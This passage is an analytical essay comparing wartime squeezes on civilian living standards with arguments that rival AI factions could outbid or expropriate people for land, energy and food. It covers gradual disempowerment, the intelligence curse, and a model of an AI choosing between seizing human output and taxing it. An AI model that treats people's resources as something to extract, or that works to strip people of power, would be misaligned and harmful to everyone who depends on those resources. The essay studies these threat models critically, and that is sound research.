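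Health measures can point in the opposite direction from spending. Purchases per head in Britain fell by 16%, but deaths of infants and of mothers in childbirth reached record lows. Both figures are probably right. A motorist who gives up a car lowers total consumption by far more than a poor family raises it by drinking more milk, but the milk does more for health. Infant deaths alone would suggest that the war had not lowered British living standards, because they do not reflect threadbare coats or damaged houses.

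Heights and weights describe only the survivors. Suppose a school has 80 children who average 131 cm and 20 from poorer homes who average 125 cm. The overall average is 129.8 cm. If hunger kills ten of the poorer children, the average rises to 130.3 cm although nobody has grown. If the famine also stunted every survivor by half a centimetre, the average would be 129.8 cm, the same as before. Birth weights are biased in a similar way, because starving women often stop conceiving and the babies born during a famine tend to have better-fed mothers.

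Height is also a poor record of a short famine. Children can catch up once they eat properly, as German working-class children did by 1923, so an army doctor who measured them as recruits might find no sign of the famine.

Death rates include the people whom the height figures miss, but they depend on how many babies and old people are in the population. In the Soviet Union, births fell, so fewer infants died, and this hid a rise in adult deaths. Comparing death rates among people of the same age solves this problem, but it does not separate hunger from other causes of death, such as influenza in Germany in 1918.

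The most reliable method is to follow the same people over time, as Japanese researchers did with railway workers and teachers whose weights they traced back to 1939. But people with regular medical records usually have steady jobs, and in wartime they often eat better than others.

### One family measured in different ways

A hypothetical family of four shows how much these measures can differ. Before the war it spends 100 crowns a month, including 60 on food. During the war it spends 108. Official prices have risen by 20%, and black-market food costs eight times its pre-war price.

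| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| Spent in shops at official prices, crowns | 100 | 60 |
| Spent on black-market food, crowns | 0 | 48 |
| Food bought, at pre-war prices | 60 | 46 |
| Other goods bought, at pre-war prices | 40 | 10 |
| Calories a day for the whole family | 10,000 | 8,500 |

A statistician who knows only the family's total spending (108) and the official price index (1.2) would divide one by the other, get 90, and report a 10% fall in living standards. This greatly understates the fall, because almost half of the money went on black-market food at eight times the old price. Dividing all the spending by eight instead gives 13.5, a fall of 86.5%, which is far too large because the family bought most of its goods in the shops.

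The correct method divides the amount spent on each purchase by the price the family actually paid. At pre-war prices, the shop goods are worth 50 crowns and the black-market food 6, a total of 56, which is a fall of 44%.

The family's calorie intake falls by only 15% because it has given up three-quarters of its clothes, fuel and household goods to protect its food, and has replaced meat with bread and potatoes, which provide more calories for the money. It still eats 1,500 fewer calories a day than it burned before the war. If longer shifts and an unheated flat make the family burn another 500 calories a day, the shortfall rises to 2,000 and all four members will lose weight faster, even though the figures in the table do not change.

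## Could rival AI systems squeeze human needs further? The argument since 2020

Every government that squeezed its civilians in the world wars still needed many of them to work and fight. Since 2020 several AI researchers have asked what would happen if that need disappeared. The danger would be greatest if AI factions were competing for resources. A faction here means a group of AI systems and any people and organisations they control. If a faction could run its own mines, factories and weapons, feeding and housing people would use land and energy and bring it nothing in return. No such faction exists, so nobody can test the argument directly, but the wartime record shows which protections held and which failed when rulers were desperate for resources.

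### From machine companies to oil states

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, imagine companies that run without any human staff. Idealistic founders might start the first ones to make finance or supply chains more open and efficient. Others could follow in mining, oil drilling and forestry, and sell raw materials to the rest. Eventually these companies might be able to sustain and expand an economy with no people in it. Humanity would lose its "trade leverage", because it could offer nothing the companies needed. Critch and Krueger credit Alan Turing with a version of this idea in 1951.

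Critch and Krueger think the threat to human survival would come from the side effects of a machine economy rather than from the loss of most jobs by itself. Such an economy would use up resources and release waste, and people can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. People would be safe only if the leading companies agreed to provide something like welfare payments and environmental protection for reasons unrelated to what people produce. Nobody would have designed this economy as a whole, so nobody would be responsible for making it safe. Critch and Krueger present this as a hazard to avoid and do not predict that it will happen.

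Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed the argument in 2025, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička 2026) summarises and then criticises it. In their account, AI systems first replace people as workers, then increasingly as managers, officials and producers of culture, and institutions slowly stop serving human interests. No AI system has to plan any of this. Kulveit and colleagues call the worst outcome "absolute disempowerment", in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until people can no longer meet their basic needs. Sen described something similar in Bengal, where people with money from war spending outbid farm labourers for rice.

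According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a future "intelligence curse" to the "resource curse", the theory that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have less democracy and worse development. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue in *Position* that a government that lives on oil revenue has less reason to look after its citizens because it does not depend on their work. They say the same would be true of a government that lived on taxes from AI companies.

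They quote a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of output:

maximum labour tax revenue / output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to the tax. If ε is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the maximum is 49% of output when owners of capital receive 35% of income and just under 5% when they receive 95%.

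Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax AI use before that happens, with a surcharge, on final sales only, for each token, the small unit of text that AI companies bill for. The tax suits what Korinek and Lockwood call the first stage of an AI economy, in which people no longer earn much but still do most of the consuming. In the second stage, AI systems also consume resources for themselves, so a tax on sales to people would miss much of the economy. Irwin and colleagues leave this second stage aside because only the most extreme forecasts include it, but absolute disempowerment would happen in that stage.

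The comparison with oil states is weaker than they suggest. They write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, which are high-income countries whose governments spend heavily on public jobs and subsidies. A government can evidently do without its citizens' labour and still feed them well. But Gulf rulers belong to the societies they govern and have reason to fear revolt, so their example cannot show what would happen if those restraints also disappeared.

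*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the squeeze into an equation that closely resembles the one for a war economy:

growth of capital = Y − C − X − wear and tear

Y is output, C is human consumption, and X is the resources that AI agents divert to goals people do not share. Moving C to the left side puts X in the place of military use in the wartime identity. The paper also describes how official statistics could hide the problem. Measured output could rise sharply because AI agents were trading with each other at high speed and filing automated lawsuits, which would not meet human needs. In a more favourable case, output grows fast enough to cover both the agents' resource use and a large increase in human consumption. The equation alone does not show which case is more likely.

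*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), one of the newest statements of the argument, separates influence from living standards. People might remain numerous and materially prosperous while permanently losing the ability to challenge decisions or change the rules. They could then do nothing if whoever controlled the resources later decided to give them less.

### The wartime limits, applied to an AI faction

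In the world wars, governments had to feed the people who made and fired their weapons. This need protected even some people whom rulers despised, such as the Soviet prisoners whom Germany wanted for its mines after 1941. A faction with fully automated production and weapons would not have this need, but full automation would be hard to achieve. As long as a faction needed electricians, miners or technicians in chip factories, those people could bargain for food for themselves and perhaps for others. Governments also never fed people only because they were useful. Britain gave invalids and children first claim on milk, and the Soviet Union issued a very small ration to dependants who had no job.

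Hungry people could also revolt, as they did in Russia in 1917. Fear of another revolution like that of 1918 made the Nazi leadership careful about cutting German bread rations. But the threat of revolt did not reliably protect people. The famines in Bengal, Greece and Java did not bring down the governments in charge, and there were no food riots in Soviet factory towns. The tsar fell partly because soldiers in the capital refused to keep shooting at crowds and joined them. Automated weapons used in place of soldiers would not refuse such orders unless they were built to.

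*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that in the long run AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Hackers can attack their systems from anywhere in the world, AI systems do not feel the loyalty or readiness for sacrifice that strong states have relied on, and automation will leave more citizens redundant and disaffected. Hacking could also threaten an AI faction, since rivals would certainly try it. Disaffected citizens are less of a danger to a faction that does not need them and has machines to guard its power plants.

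Jedlička makes a better objection, about timing. He objects that in the gradual scenarios every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. But people respond to what they expect. They could organise, strike or vote against automation years before any faction could do without them, and he thinks that the expectation of advanced AI alone could cause some of the most serious disruption. This makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but it is unclear who would win the conflict, and a government that felt threatened by its own workers might automate faster.

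Wartime rulers mostly belonged to the population they were squeezing. British ministers worried about the public mood because they depended on it, and officials everywhere had relatives who stood in queues. Where rulers were outsiders, this restraint was weak or absent. In 1941, German planners proposed starving tens of millions of Soviet people while they argued over small cuts to the German meat ration. Many of the worst famines of the Second World War struck people under foreign rule or siege, though Henan and the Soviet factory towns are exceptions. AI systems would be outsiders in a more basic way, because they do not eat, and a ruined harvest or polluted river need not harm them. If a faction included human leaders, they would still need food and clean air, but a few thousand people are easy to supply, so meeting their needs would not protect anyone else.

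Expecting the war to end gave governments a reason to keep people healthy for the peace, but it also let them make deeper cuts than they could have sustained permanently. The Soviet Union, for example, could let its equipment wear out in 1942 but had to start investing again the following year. Rival AI factions with no end to their competition in sight would have to keep reinvesting without even a short break to avoid falling behind, and anything they spent on people would slow their growth.

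Finally, allies and charities sent food. American supplies reached Britain and the Soviet Union, Swedish ships brought grain to Greece, and Quakers fed German children after the First World War. All this help came from places that had escaped the worst shortages and had food to spare. People under an AI faction could hope for similar help only if another faction, or a country outside the competition, still cared about human welfare and had resources to spare. Rivalry could also delay the aid. Regular relief shipments to blockaded Greece began only in the second half of 1942, although the famine had started the year before.

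### The case against the argument

The fullest criticism comes from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Its first objection is that people own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of companies, land and machines, who are human. If they do earn wages, those wages may fall to the cost of running them, since companies can quickly build more computers and run more copies. If AI wages stay high, governments can tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. People could also have AI systems invest for them, so they would need no special skill to keep up.

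*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate legal form for AI agents, also argues that the gains from automation have to go somewhere, and that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They could therefore redistribute the gains, especially to those who lose their jobs.

Ownership and votes would help a great deal as long as someone enforces them, but the war years show what can happen otherwise. Vietnamese farmers owned their rice, but the French administration made them sell it for about a third of the market price. Germans had tens of billions of marks in savings, which bought almost nothing during the war and nearly vanished in 1948. Indians had no vote for the cabinet in London that decided whether to send grain ships to Bengal. Most people today also own little capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concedes that only a small fraction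 of humanity would receive significant income from capital, and treats extreme concentration of power among a few people as a much more likely danger than the disempowerment of everyone.

Its second objection is that AI systems may be aligned, meaning that they do what people want. An aligned system would warn its owners if they were about to lose control or let people starve. Handing decisions to it could leave people better off, since human leaders are often selfish or incompetent. Millions of AI systems could also work on making their successors more reliable. The critic guesses, without a calculation, that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The estimate also leaves open what would happen if the AI systems faithfully served a small group of owners who were indifferent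 to everyone else.

Rivals may also be able to bargain. The critic expects only a few countries and companies to lead in AI, so their leaders could meet and agree on limits. Their situation resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each side gains by racing ahead while the other holds back, but both lose if both race. Because they meet repeatedly, each can punish the other for breaking an agreement. A gradual problem also leaves time to respond. These are good reasons to doubt that competition would force everyone into ruin. But governments fought both world wars even though they knew that fighting was ruinous and had only a few opponents to negotiate with.

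The critic also tries to construct the best case for the other side, and finds it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies operate across several geopolitical blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their products. AI systems that sometimes pursue their own worthless goals are profitable, and their users come to see nothing wrong with this behavior. People who object deploy less AI and fall behind. Humanity's share of resources shrinks even though no AI system has tried to seize power.

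Thompson (2025), an economist at the University of Mississippi, makes the opposing case more formally in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. He accepts that an AI system might be far stronger than people and indifferent to their welfare, and asks whether it would still benefit from ruining them. In his example, people own zinc, which the AI needs. If governments can punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. If governments cannot, but people can move to a rival AI's territory, it takes only part of the zinc so that people will stay.

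If people have nowhere to go, the AI can take everything once, after which they produce little, or tax them moderately for ever. Thompson shows that it prefers the tax when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

S is what the AI gets in the first year if it takes everything, s is what it gets in each later year after doing so, T is the yearly tax, and δ is how much it values next year's income compared with this year's. If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 30, the AI chooses the tax as long as δ is at least 0.78. Thompson expects advanced AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He warns against the proposal to make AI short-sighted for safety, since a short-sighted AI would be more likely to take everything at once.

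In his model, people can also defend themselves by producing only enough for their own needs until the AI pays in advance, because it cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined. The worst outcome therefore occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI cares little about the future. German-occupied Europe partly supports this reasoning, since Germany got far more out of France, where most people survived and kept working, than out of the devastated east.

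The model depends on people producing something that the AI could not get more cheaply without them. If its machines can run the mine equally well after it has driven the people out, it gets 100 every year, so s equals S. The left side of the inequality is then zero, and no amount of patience makes the tax worthwhile. Thompson replies in a footnote that even an AI that is better at everything might leave mining to people, to free its own capacity for harder problems. This is the theory of comparative advantage, which shows that some trade could benefit both sides, but not that people would earn enough to cover the food, land and energy they use. If a mining robot costs less to run than a miner costs to feed, the AI gains by replacing the miner and using the farmland for something else.

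### A small share of a much larger economy

A smaller human share may not matter if output grows enough. Suppose people now use 65% of output, and their share falls to 5% while output grows tenfold. They would then have 50 units out of 1,000 instead of 65 out of 100, a loss of 23%. That is close to the fall in German consumption per head between 1938 and 1942. It would be unpleasant, but far from starvation if people divided what remained fairly evenly.

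| Human consumption compared with today | Output unchanged | Output × 10 | Output × 13 | Output × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human share falls from 65% to 5% | 8% | 77% | 100% | 769% |
| Human share falls from 65% to 1% | 2% | 15% | 20% | 154% |

The table assumes a constant population. If people's share of output is 5%, they break even once output has grown thirteenfold, and with hundredfold growth they are nearly eight times as rich as before. Timing also matters, because tenfold growth takes 78 years at 3% a year but only about nine at 30%. If the human share fell before output grew, people could go hungry before the average person became prosperous. Irwin and colleagues note that British wages stagnated for about forty years in the early Industrial Revolution while output per worker rose rapidly.

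The calculation also treats output as a single good that people can buy as much of as their income allows. But the supply of land is nearly fixed, even if machines can make more machines. Suppose that before the change all the land in an economy grows food, which is worth a tenth of total output, and people buy all of it for 10 of their 65 units. Output then grows tenfold to 1,000 units, and AI systems need land for power plants and data centres. Land still earns a tenth of output, which is now 100 units, but people have only 50. Even if they bought nothing else, they could pay for only half the land they used before, and so would have half the food.

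More growth would not help. If output reached 10,000, people would have 500 units and the land would cost 1,000, so they could still afford only half of it. If demand from AI systems raised land's share of output to a fifth, they could afford only a quarter. By May 1943, farm labourers in parts of Bengal had lost about the same share of their power to buy rice. Output statistics that valued everything at the old prices, as in the first sum, would show neither problem.

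The optimistic result could still hold for three reasons. If people owned the land, its rising price would make them richer, and they could keep as much as they needed to grow food. Farmers might also find ways to grow much more food on less land. And AI systems might not need cropland, since solar panels work in deserts. But all three could fail for people who owned nothing and lived where energy and land were scarce.

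Feeding people takes little energy compared with running an advanced economy. A person who eats 2,500 calories a day uses energy at a rate of about 120 watts, less than many individual AI chips. For all eight billion people, this comes to about one terawatt, roughly a twentieth of the energy the world now uses. A faction with even a slight preference for keeping people alive could easily spare that much, but wartime governments sometimes let people die when saving them would have taken fairly few resources, as in Bengal. Farmland would be harder to spare. Crops store around 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, while a solar panel turns about 20% into electricity, so a faction desperate for power would get far more from a field by covering it with panels.

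### How much AI takes today

The economy of 2026 is far from this situation. Klein (2026) calculates in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that American businesses spent 2.5% of national output on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings in the third quarter of 2026. The average for 2009 to 2024 was 1.3%, so the AI boom accounts for perhaps 1.2 percentage points.

Epoch AI's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (2026) gives lower figures for the first quarter of the year. It puts all computing infrastructure at about 1.5% of output, up from about 0.7% before the boom, and the part due to AI at about 0.8%. Epoch AI estimates the AI part by projecting the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending, counting everything above it as AI, and then adding data-centre buildings and networking equipment. Klein's total is higher partly because it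 covers a later quarter and includes all telecoms equipment.

| Share of national output | % |
|---|---|
| AI data centres, United States, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 0.8 |
| Computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings, United States, third quarter of 2026 (Klein) | 2.5 |
| Military spending, United States, 1940 | 2 |
| Military spending, United States, 1941 | 11 |
| Military spending, United States, 1943 | 42 |
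| Military spending, Britain, 1943 | 55 |
| Military spending, Soviet Union, 1942 | 61 |

Even the broader figure is only about a seventeenth of the American military burden in 1943. A Brookings paper projects that spending on AI infrastructure, including power systems, will average 3.63% of American output from 2025 through 2032, or $10.3 trillion in total, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). That share would be larger than in two earlier American infrastructure booms but less than a tenth of the wartime peak.

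The share is low now but could rise. The American military burden was also that low in 1940, and then rose about twentyfold in three years. But the government ordered that increase and could tax, borrow and ration to pay for it, while AI companies have to persuade investors and customers. In *AI data centers*, Epoch AI reports that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth would increasingly depend on outside money.

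AI investment also differs from military spending because companies build data centres to sell services to people and other businesses, whereas civilians could not consume tanks. Much of the equipment also comes from abroad. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI-related investment added about as much to American growth as AI-related imports subtracted. In terms of the wartime identity, foreign supply is covering a large part of the buildout, so American consumers have less to give up.

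Electricity is the clearest case in which households and AI already compete for the same resource. An MIT working paper estimates that data centres have raised American residential power rates by 2.1% (EconoTimes, *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%*, 2026). The average price in July 2026 was 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the estimate applies to that price, data centres account for about 0.4 cents of it, or about $3.40 a month for a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours. This increase is far smaller than the wartime rise in the price of rice in Bengal.

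Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that data centres may use 11.8% of American electricity by 2030, which could push bills up further. A study covered in CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) found that poorer rural households bear a disproportionate share of the cost.
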